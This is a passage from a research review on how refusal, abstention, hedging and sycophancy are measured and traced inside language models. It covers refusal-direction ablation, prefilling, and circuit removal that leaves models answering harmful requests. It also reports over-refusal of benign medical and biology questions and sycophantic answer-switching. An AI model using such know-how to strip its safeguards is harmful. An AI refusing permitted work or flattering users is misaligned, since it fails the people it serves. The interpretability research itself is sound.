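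Their explanation builds on earlier work on how models pick a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified "Correct Letter" heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out why similar heads in Haiku attend to the correct option.

An attention head gives every earlier position in the text a score, and it copies more information from positions with higher scores. Kamath and colleagues divided these scores among features, which are patterns in the internal state that researchers can link to a recognisable meaning. Suppose the current position contains features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and an earlier position contains features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. The score is then

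$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, f_i^\top W g_j$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. (The full expression also has terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.) Each pair of features therefore raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature is active on the right option. Another feature, at the end of the prompt, is active when the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer. Together they raise the right option's score, so the head copies that option's letter.

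Goel and colleagues tested three explanations for the wrong answers. The first was that the statement of harmful intent changed which answer the model represented as correct. In 93% of cases it did not. The "correct answer" feature was weaker overall but still more active on the right option. The second was that the attention heads still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. They ruled this out because the heads no longer attended reliably to the right option.

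The third explanation, that refusal features interfere with the heads, fitted the evidence. One feature, named "refuse and redirect", was active at the end of the prompt and combined with harm-detection features on earlier text to lower the attention score. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

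The example below uses invented numbers to show how this can produce a near-tie.

| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer needed" with "correct answer" | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| "Refuse and redirect" with harm detection | −3.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The second row lowers the right option's share of the attention that the head divides between the two options from 95% to 52%.

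Goel and colleagues then suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, which restored accuracy to 93%. Strengthening a harm-detection feature on the wrong option, so that it too seemed harmful, restored accuracy to 81%. But weakening that feature on the right option did not consistently restore accuracy. They suggest the model may detect harm through several features and layers, so suppressing one is not enough.

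The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The vulnerability therefore depends on that training, although the base model may already have contained parts of the mechanism.

The "refuse and redirect" feature is also active in ordinary conversations where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. This suggests that studying a forced choice can still reveal a mechanism that operates in open conversation. But they present the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

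### What does 48% mean with two options?

Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was withholding answers strategically. Psychophysics suggests that accuracy can't settle this when there are only two options, though Goel and colleagues don't draw that inference.

Haiku got 62 of the 129 questions right, and random guessing would get about 64 or 65. Haiku could have got this score by being nearly undecided on every question, or by firmly choosing the right answer to 62 questions and the wrong answer to 67. Only a model that withheld the right answer every time would stand out, because it would score close to 0%.

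A preference for one letter could produce the same result. If harmful intent made the model always choose "A", and "A" was correct for half the questions, the model would score about 50%. Swapping the options would reveal this.

The internal evidence is more useful than the accuracy for judging whether the model deliberately answers wrongly. Under harm pressure, the model attended about equally to the two options, often slightly more to the wrong one. That fits near-indecision better than a deliberate plan to give the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues also don't describe any step in which the model identifies the right answer in order to avoid it.

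Even if attention is evenly divided on average, the model could still be making firm choices that go in opposite directions on different questions. Measuring the logit difference between "A" and "B" on each question would help check this. Values close to zero would suggest indecision, while two clusters far from zero would suggest firm choices. A two-token score suits this check because the question has only two answers.

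### The first token and the written answer

Researchers had known for some time that letter scores could misrepresent what a model writes. A common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of the letters as the first token of the answer, ignoring all other tokens. The scoring method, as well as the prompt, therefore forces a choice among the letters.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this score with the full answers of six models. They used general-knowledge questions and 414 opinion-survey questions, and trained a classifier to identify the option given in each written answer. On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

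Refusals explained part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 refused as many as 51.4% of the opinion questions, and it refused every question in a general-knowledge category about moral scenarios. A score that compares only letters still records an answer to each refused question. Stricter instructions to give a letter generally reduced refusals, and Epifantsev and colleagues later found the same with hazardous questions.

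The disagreement had other causes too. When the prompt included an example whose answer was "C", first-token scoring gave "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared models' first-token answers with their written answers and found mismatch rates between 10.2% and 56.8% in four models. When the researchers reordered the options or introduced typing errors, the written answers were usually more consistent than the first-token answers. Mistral 7B, which had the lowest mismatch rate, was the exception, with about equal consistency on both measures. So the first token is a reasonable substitute for the written answer when a model reliably starts with a letter.

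These models are now old, but the problem persisted in somewhat newer ones. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They describe two kinds of failure. The most likely first token may not be a letter, or it may be a letter that doesn't represent the choice, such as the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

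Inserting the start of an answer, such as "The correct option is:", into the model's reply reduced both problems. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model. This technique, called prefilling, began as a way to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, so using it in a study of refusal could remove the behaviour being measured.

### Format effects on other safety tests

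Multiple choice can also change how safe a model appears on tests that don't involve hazardous knowledge. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both formats.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that avoid sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Answers that avoid social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthful answers | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Correct answers to general-knowledge questions | 85.4% | 76.2% |

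The models appeared safer in open answers than in multiple choice, but they also got fewer general-knowledge questions right. The sycophancy gap between the two formats ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Multiple choice shows the model the sycophantic answer, which might make the model more likely to choose it.

Gringras extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers automatically but used another language model to judge the open-ended answers. A lenient or strict judge could therefore create part of these gaps without any change in what the models do.

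In some studies, models look worse when they answer in open text. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that no model differed significantly from human judgments on a five-point scale, but nine of eleven differed significantly in open text, and most of those nine supported restrictions on rights more often than people did. *GYROval* (2026) reviews research on value questions and describes the direction of the effect as disputed. It also cites Moore and colleagues, who found models relatively consistent across formats.

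*Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking an option. They gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. If the models had been forced to pick an option, each of those answers would have looked like a preference. Some models may just tend to say "Depends", though.

Two studies that Epifantsev and colleagues discuss are closer to refusal. Chen and colleagues turned harmful requests into multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful, which led to more violations of safety policy across 14 models. Góral and colleagues gave models reasoning questions with no correct option, and alignment-trained models tended to pick a wrong option anyway. Neither study looked inside the models, but both suggest that the effect of a forced choice on Llama is not unique to that model.

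### Claude Fable 5 refuses multiple-choice questions

There is an apparent counterexample in a much stronger model. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found substantial refusal on three multiple-choice medical tests:

| Test | Questions refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
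| MedXpertQA, with images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |

GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the two text tests. Okonkwo and colleagues had expected refusals to cluster in open questions, but concluded that "Format does not predict which benchmarks are affected". Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the questions in one open test of rare-disease diagnosis, but very few in some other open tests.

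This shows that a multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee an answer. It is weak evidence against the effect in Llama, because the open and multiple-choice tests contained different questions. The prompt also let the model write other text before putting the letter on the last line. In Llama, listing the options without demanding a bare letter left much of the refusal in place.

Something other than the model may have caused many of the refusals. On the text version of MedXpertQA, the responses to 266 of the 305 refused questions contained no text, which suggests that something blocked them before the model had written anything. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of a model with extra safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that separate AI classifiers decide what to block. Anthropic deliberately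 blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and an update in August reduced the number of blocks by about 85%.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether these classifiers caused the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, suggests the same explanation as the empty replies. The system blocked 43 of 120 general-knowledge questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, even though the prompt told Fable 5 to reply with only a letter. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

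A classifier that reads the question can block it regardless of the answer format. To test whether telling Fable 5 to pick a letter affects the model's own refusals, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without that instruction while the classifiers are switched off.

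## Do refusal scores, and circuits found with them, match what the model writes?

Refusal scores usually match what an unmodified model writes. They are less reliable once researchers have altered the model, and testing a circuit always requires altering the model. In the most direct test so far, on Qwen2.5-7B, the score ranked two circuits correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. One scored 86% and kept 88% of the effect on written refusals, while the other scored 71% and kept 30%.

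Much of that error seems to come from averaging log-odds and then converting the average to a percentage. Reading only the first word of the answer also causes errors, mostly when a model refuses in unusual words.

### One number for many ways to refuse

The most reliable way to tell whether a model refuses a request is to let it write an answer and then judge the text. This is slow, because a 100-token answer takes about 100 runs of the model, and a person or a second model must then read it. Arditi and colleagues needed a faster method because they had a candidate refusal direction for every layer and for several token positions, and wanted to test each one on many prompts.

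They noticed that each model begins most of its refusals with one of very few tokens. For Llama models it is "I", and for Qwen models it is "I" or "As". They add up the probabilities of these tokens at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its first word. If $R$ is the set of refusal tokens, then

$$P_R = \sum_{t \in R} p_t \qquad\qquad \text{refusal log-odds} = \log\frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}$$

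A value of 0 means the model is as likely to open with a refusal token as not. At +5 the probability of a refusal token is 99.3%, and at −5 it is 0.7%.

The score takes a single run to compute and is continuous. If a patch lowers the probability of a refusal opening from 99.9% to 90%, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 2.2, but a count of refusals on a few dozen prompts might barely change. Circuit searches such as EAP-IG also need a continuous score because they use its slope, and a judge's verdict of "refusal" or "not a refusal" has no slope.

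Log-odds also avoid some faults of a two-token score. In the invented example where a patch made a model hedge instead of refuse, the logit difference between refusing and complying stayed at 2. The refusal log-odds would fall from 1.9 to −2.0, because hedging tokens count as non-refusals. Moving probability from "I" to "Sorry" doesn't change the log-odds if both tokens are in the refusal set.

The score counts every token outside the refusal set as not refusing, even nonsense, so a low score can mean either that a patch broke the model or that it made the model comply. For example, if a patch made 50,000 tokens equally likely and only one of them was a refusal token, the log-odds of refusal would be −10.8.

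### How well do the openings predict refusal?

Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" began 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. This check is partly circular, because they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A refusal worded differently would have counted as an ordinary answer.

For Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers began with "I" or "As". But Qwen refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 answers, so about 354 refusals and 232 other answers began with these tokens. Roughly 40% of the answers that the score would flag were therefore not refusals. The same tokens are much better evidence of refusal on harmful prompts, where refusals are common, than on a mixed set where refusals are rare.

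*SDialog* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, avoids the circularity by grouping answers by whether the request was harmful. Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its answer to harmful requests, while the most likely first word for harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26. But this comparison doesn't measure what the model went on to write.

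Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested whether searching for known refusal phrases at the start of an answer catches refusals. They had seven models answer 2,650 prompts, and three other models decided by majority whether each answer was a refusal. The phrase search missed 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals but 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

Qwen2.5-7B's refusals are less varied on plainly harmful requests. It refused 91 of 100, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Most of the missed refusals came from the other prompts, which included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Across the seven models, most missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or an unlisted form of refusal. Only 4.3% opened as if the model would comply and declined later.

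The 20% figure shows that a fixed set of openings can work for one model and miss many refusals by another. It is not the error rate of refusal log-odds, because a refusal that begins "I don't think" may be missing from a list of phrases and still open with "I".

Two results on predicting refusals appear to conflict. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of the words "I can't", which cover about 88% of the model's refusals. This score had an AUROC of 0.764 against labels of the full responses. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and it predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 in all seven models they tested.

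The models, prompts and labels differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the second result makes it unlikely that the main problem is measuring before the model writes its first word, because the model's state at that point already contains nearly all the information needed to predict a refusal. The probability of one particular phrase captures much less of that information.

The classifier predicted the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token. Sampling can change whether the model refuses. Howard and colleagues took prompts whose greedy answer was a refusal and sampled ten answers to each at a very high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. For 15% to 38% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

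### Why an altered model can be different

Like a two-token score, refusal log-odds track the refusal rate only while the chosen openings account for a steady share of refusals. The model was trained to start its refusals in a certain way, but this pattern may not hold when a researcher removes a direction or corrupts most of the model's connections.

The effects of removing the refusal direction are especially hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues' results suggested that this direction directly promotes words of refusal, so removing it may suppress those words but leave some of the model's tendency to refuse. Howard and colleagues found signs that the wording forms late. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" first became the top prediction in layer 22 or 23 of 28. Intervening on those last layers could change how the model refuses without changing whether it does.

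Altered models produce misleading openings. Some of the answers that Arditi and colleagues print begin "I'm happy to help! However", and others begin "I cannot" and continue with "However, I can". A score based on the opening words would misjudge both. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which proposes a better way to remove a refusal direction, reports that in Gemma-2-9B the refusal opening disappears but the rest of the answer still deflects the request.

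Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because much of the relevant text comes after the point where the score is read. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such a model away from refusing by intervening at the end of the prompt. At most 39% of the answers complied when the researchers kept the model's original reasoning, compared with 70% when they suppressed the reasoning. The original reasoning evidently restored some refusals that steering would otherwise have prevented.

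### Two circuits in Qwen2.5-7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested whether circuits with high refusal scores also produce written refusals. Their clean and corrupted runs used the same harmful prompt, but in the corrupted run they removed the refusal direction at every layer. The refusal log-odds averaged 4.94 in the clean runs and −12.64 in the corrupted ones.

They built circuits in two ways. The direct method ranks all the connections between input and output with EAP-IG and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The two-stage method first finds connections before layer 15 that rebuild the model's position along the refusal direction, then finds connections after layer 15 that turn the result into a first word. The two sets had 699 and 10,000 connections, respectively.

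The two-stage circuit was more faithful at all four sizes they compared, by 10 to 16 percentage points. At the largest size, 10,699 connections, they also used both circuits to generate answers to 64 harmful prompts. WildGuard, a model other researchers trained to recognise refusals, labelled the answers.

| What keeps its clean activations | Faithfulness on the score | Refusals out of 64 | Share of the refusal gap kept |
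|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 63 | 100% |
| Two-stage circuit | 85.6% | 58 | 88.4% |
| Direct circuit | 71.1% | 33 | 30.2% |
| Nothing (direction removed) | 0% | 20 | 0% |

The last column applies the faithfulness formula to refusals instead of log-odds. For the direct circuit, this gives (33 − 20)/(63 − 20), or 30.2%.

The score ranked the two circuits correctly, and the better one passed the usual 85% threshold while the other failed. But the circuits were only 14.5 points apart on the score, compared with 58 points apart in what they wrote. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since their refusal rates differed by 39 points (95% confidence interval 27 to 52).

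Ranking two such different circuits correctly doesn't show that the score could rank similar ones. The paper's one closer comparison is too small to settle this. A direct circuit with 21,605 connections scored 86.5%, slightly more than the two-stage circuit, and refused 12 of 16 prompts from a separate test. With so few prompts, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

They scored another circuit, which carries the effect of steering, at each token of the answer. It scored 87% and passed on 93% of the steering's effect on written refusals, so a high score again went with a strong effect on what the model wrote.

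### Why a mean of log-odds isn't a refusal rate

Faithfulness weights every step along the log-odds scale equally, but moving along most of the range from −12.6 to 4.9 barely changes what the model writes. The next table converts each faithfulness value back into log-odds, and then into the probability of a refusal opening.

| Faithfulness | Mean log-odds | Probability of a refusal opening | Written refusals |
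|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −12.6 | 0.0003% | 31% |
| 50% | −3.8 | 2% | not tested |
| 71.1% (direct) | −0.1 | 47% | 52% |
| 85.6% (two-stage) | 2.4 | 92% | 91% |
| 100% | 4.9 | 99% | 98% |

The conversion uses the clean and corrupted averages that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report for another experiment with the same corruption. It assumes that these averages apply here and that every prompt matches them.

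On these assumptions, a circuit could recover half of the log-odds gap and still open with a refusal only 2% of the time. The chance of refusal changes fastest between 71% and 86% of the gap, where the odds of refusal rise from about even to more than ten to one. For the two circuits, the converted scores are very close to the rates at which they wrote refusals. The score therefore seems to have contained roughly the right information, but expressing it as a share of the log-odds gap hid the difference between the circuits.

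The close match may be partly luck, because the same mean log-odds can correspond to different refusal rates. If ten prompts each have log-odds of 2, the model opens with a refusal 88% of the time. If five have log-odds of 5 and five have −1, the mean is still 2, but the model opens with a refusal only 63% of the time on average. A few extreme prompts can also shift the mean a lot while affecting very few answers. Converting each prompt's log-odds to a probability before averaging would avoid both problems and require no extra runs.

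### Refusals that remain after the direction is gone

The first row of the table is where the conversion fails. With the refusal direction removed, the mean log-odds imply about three refusal openings in a million, but 20 of 64 answers were refusals. Other tests in the same paper found fewer:

| Test | Refusals by the unmodified model | Refusals with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit of the 3,000 highest-ranked connections | 60 of 64 | 4 of 64 |
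| Two-stage against direct | 63 of 64 | 20 of 64 |
| Larger direct circuit | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

All three tests removed the direction at every layer. If the prompts are comparable, the gap between 4 and 20 is too large to be due to chance. The unmodified model's refusals also differ, so something besides the removal probably changed, perhaps the choice of prompts, the answer length or the sampling method. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't explain the difference.

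The choice of baseline affects the headline result. If the comparison of the two circuits had started from 4 remaining refusals instead of 20, the direct circuit would have kept 49% of the gap instead of 30%, and the two-stage circuit 92% instead of 88%. The difference of 25 written refusals between the circuits doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is the safer number to quote.

The mean doesn't show whether the remaining refusals opened with unusual words. In the first test, if four prompts had log-odds of 0 and the other 60 averaged −13.5, the mean would still be −12.6, so every remaining refusal could have begun with "I". In the second test, 20 prompts at 0 would require the other 44 to average −18.4. That is less plausible, so at least some of those 20 refusals probably began with something other than "I". Qwen2.5-7B is also the model whose refusals Howard and colleagues' phrases missed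 most often. The log-odds for each prompt would settle the question.

A second discrepancy doesn't depend on the baseline. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu corrupted the two-stage circuit and left everything else clean, the score fell by 99.65% of the full gap, to almost the same value as when they removed the direction everywhere. But the model refused only 2 of 64 prompts (3%) with the circuit corrupted, compared with 20 (31%) with the direction removed. The corrupted circuit may have made the model more willing to comply, or it may have damaged the model more badly. Refusal labels don't distinguish these cases, because a garbled answer isn't a refusal either.

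The way researchers choose the direction may also make the score look more decisive than it is. Among candidates that pass some other checks, Arditi and colleagues pick the one whose removal gives the lowest average refusal log-odds on harmful prompts, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu follow their criteria. Removing a direction chosen this way is bound to lower the score, but the selection does not favour candidates that also prevent refusals with other openings.

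Only the score supports one of the paper's main claims. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu corrupted the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, which lowered the mean log-odds to −9.7. Corrupting random sets of the same size left the mean between 4.55 and 4.70, so the damage was specific to the selected connections. Restoring only the model's position along the refusal direction at layer 15 then raised the mean to 4.1, a recovery of 94.2%. The claim is probably right, because the score and the written answers agreed well at high log-odds, but the restored model's written answers would be better evidence.

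### Other ways to define the target

Other refusal studies from 2026 avoid scoring a single opening token, though their targets have problems of their own. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, look for a circuit that can write refusals by itself. They studied models with little or no safety training, which refuse only some harmful requests. They gave every neuron in the MLPs an on–off switch, froze the model's weights and trained only the switches, using 100 harmful prompts that each came with a written refusal and a harmful answer. The training had three aims:

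- the neurons that stay on should make the refusal likely when all others are off;
- the remaining neurons, without those, should make the harmful answer likely;
- the first group should be as small as possible.

The target is the whole text of the answer, so the search doesn't depend on a guess about the first word. Yu and colleagues then tested the result on 50 harmful prompts from another data set:

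| Model | Refusals, whole model | Circuit alone | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

Each circuit contained less than 1% of the neurons. But a circuit that always refuses is a poor description of a model that refuses 16% of the time. The indirect-object circuits had a similar problem when they overshot the whole model's logit difference. The test also used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the isolated circuit responds to harm or would refuse harmless requests too.

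Removing the circuit gives better evidence about the model itself. When it was removed, refusals on a separate set of 159 harmful prompts fell to less than 1% in all three models, and a safety classifier labelled 88% to 91% of the answers harmful. Yu and colleagues looked for refusals only in the first 150 characters, so they could have missed later ones, but probably few, given how many answers were labelled harmful. Switching off the same number of random neurons had smaller effects, though in Qwen it still cut refusals from 61% to 23%.

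They also repeated the search on one model from different starting points. The circuits all worked, but on average they shared only 26% of their combined neurons. Makou and colleagues also found unstable circuits when they used KL divergence on a much simpler task. Judging circuits by the text the model writes evidently doesn't bring the search any closer to a single set of components.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) replace the single opening with more than 100 refusal openings and more than 100 compliant ones. They append one of each to the same harmful prompt to get a clean and a corrupted run. They use EAP-IG to find the components that account for the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token predictions.

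This score covers many wordings and the whole vocabulary, but it measures something different, because it is read after the model has already "written" its refusal or agreement. A component that only tracks which opening came before could score highly without helping the model decide to refuse.

Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned only the components in their circuits to make a model refuse one category of request, and compared the result with fine-tuning the same type of component throughout the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit-only version refused 83.6% of crime-related requests and 2.6% of harmless ones, while the unrestricted version refused 86.0% and 15.4%. For sexual content, both versions refused about 64% of the harmful requests, but the circuit-only version refused more of the harmless ones (7.2% against 3.8%). So the circuits sometimes identify useful places to edit, but these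 results don't show that the unedited model relies on them to refuse.

*CircuitSteer* instead reads the model's internal features at the first token it generates, on the view that the model typically commits to refusing there. It then counts refusals by keyword on 100 prompts, so it still relies on stock phrases, but at a later step.

### Does it matter that there is more than one refusal direction?

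It matters more for removing refusals than for causing them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others lacked essential information, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person with a body. For each set, they calculated a direction in the usual way, from 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones.

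In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 may still share part of their mechanism. They have this cosine if each combines a shared part with an equally large part of its own. Joad and colleagues' analysis of the model's internal features supports something like this, in which all kinds of refusal use a core set of features and others are specific to particular styles and subjects.

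Their steering results are consistent with this. Adding any of the 11 directions made three small models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed in the style of response, with some producing refusals that cited a policy and others producing requests for more information or softer deflections. A score based on a set of opening tokens can easily register this difference in style as a change in *whether* the model refuses, because a request for more information seldom starts with "I cannot".

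The differences between the directions are clearer when they are removed. Removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals of those requests, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or personal ones. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly. These tests used 200 prompts and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

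Ifebi and colleagues also cite Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions in which every direction can control refusal. If so, finding one direction that works doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

The practical consequence for the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B is limited. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested only harmful requests, the kind for which removing a single direction worked best in Joad and colleagues' models. They also say that restoring one direction after damage doesn't show that all refusal is one-dimensional. Some refusals remained after they removed the first direction. A second direction might explain some of these, but so might different wording, and we can't tell which from the log-odds. Someone studying why a model asks for missing details, or says it cannot open a file, would need to calculate the direction from requests that prompt those responses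 and choose new opening tokens.

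## What about hedging, sycophancy and deception, which have no fixed opening words?

A score read at the first word can work for one kind of hedging, when a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. The first word usually shows that the model is declining, and the score agrees with the full answer about 98% of the time. Doubt expressed inside an answer, flattery and lying are harder to score because they can begin with any word.

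The most detailed evidence on sycophancy comes from judging text generated by Qwen2.5-7B. A small circuit carries the effect of steering the model away from sycophancy, but the circuits that make it sycophantic seem to be much larger. This difference could be due to sycophancy itself or to the prompts that the researchers compared. Most of the evidence on lying comes from true-or-false questions, so we can learn little from it about deception in ordinary conversation.

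### Declining to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no answer. They collected the first tokens of replies such as "I don't know" and "Insufficient evidence" into an abstention set $\mathcal{A}$. Their score compares the highest logit outside this set with the highest logit inside it:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \notin \mathcal{A}} x_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} x_t$$

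$\Delta$ is a logit difference whose two tokens can change from prompt to prompt. A positive value means the model prefers to answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases on average.

The models always picked the most likely token, so the sign shows whether the reply starts with a token from the abstention set. The match could be worse if the models sampled their answers. Suppose one abstention token has a 10% probability, and 30 answers start with different tokens, with a probability of 3% each. The model would answer 90% of the time, but $\Delta$ would be log(3/10), or −1.2, which counts as abstaining. Refusal log-odds avoid this problem because they add up the probabilities.

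To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable switch. They trained the switches to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then checked which switches stayed in place when pushed to open or close. The resulting circuits contained a median of 5.2% of the components. Components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often detect that a question is unanswerable, but that the correction comes too late and is too weak.

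Some of their evidence has another possible explanation. Removing the components that favour answering should make a model abstain more, but it flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. They suggest that these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, and removing them did shrink the separation between the two kinds. But nonsense from a damaged model also counts as answering here, just as it counts as not refusing in refusal log-odds. The same problem could affect their finding that extreme amplification can eliminate wrongful abstentions but not wrongful answers. Reading the altered models' replies would help to settle this.

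The study also shows that adding up the components' contributions loses information. A small classifier given each circuit component's contribution separately distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.864, 8.2 points better than $\Delta$. A classifier given the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than $\Delta$. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the improvement is a gain in sensitivity and not just a change of criterion.

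### Doubt by degrees

A model can express many degrees of doubt between a flat answer and "I don't know". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces this view of hedging to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership of a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make it fuzzier or less fuzzy. A model can write "maybe Bournemouth", or "Bournemouth, I think", or give a confident paragraph and add a warning at the end. The last two can start with the same token as a confident answer. Abstentions also vary in form, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its judge model to include replies that point out a problem with the question.

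Researchers can't avoid the difficulty by assuming that models hedge on questions they get wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) coded hedging in models' free answers and found it in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Contrasting the two groups would therefore mostly compare unhedged answers with each other.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, started from the text instead. They sampled several answers to each question and had a judge model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then calculated a direction in the usual way from the questions whose answers expressed the most and least doubt. Adding this direction made three models' answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. The method doesn't need a pair of tokens, and they tested it on free text.

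However, the answers that express the most doubt include refusals to answer, so the direction may combine hedging with abstention. Ji and colleagues used the direction to match the doubt a model expressed to how much its sampled answers differed in meaning. In Llama 3.1, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, averaged over three data sets, but the share of questions the model declined also rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

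The direction for abstaining also depends on why the model abstains. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model can't have information on, and harmful requests. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant part, such as a real or invented book title, and used a judge model to read the free-form answers. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarities between the most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19, whereas Joad and colleagues had typically found 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The difference may come from the models, but closer matching of the prompts may also have removed similarities unrelated to abstaining.

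The three directions still affected one another's behaviours. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model said an invented actress had played a character it had previously said it couldn't recall. Trying to reduce a model's refusals could therefore also cause it to make things up more often.

Ji et al. and Itai et al. found directions but did not trace circuits, and Nguyen et al. traced a circuit but did not measure degrees of doubt. None of these studies shows which components make a model hedge partway through an answer.

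### What counts as sycophancy?

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. This is the easiest form to score, because the two answers offer a natural pair of tokens. But a model can also be sycophantic by praising a bad poem, approving of something cruel the user has done, or correcting a mistake so gently that the user doesn't notice.

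Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured how much a refuse-or-comply label misses about sycophancy. A judge model scored 8,830 responses from Gemini models from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and separately for refusal. Whether a response refused or complied explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Without added instructions, responses to prompts that demanded praise for the user's intellect averaged 3.27 for sycophancy, compared with 1.72 for responses to unethical proposals. A request for praise contains nothing harmful to refuse, so a refusal label is of little use there. Some responses refused and flattered at once, with phrases such as "I respect your perspective, but...".

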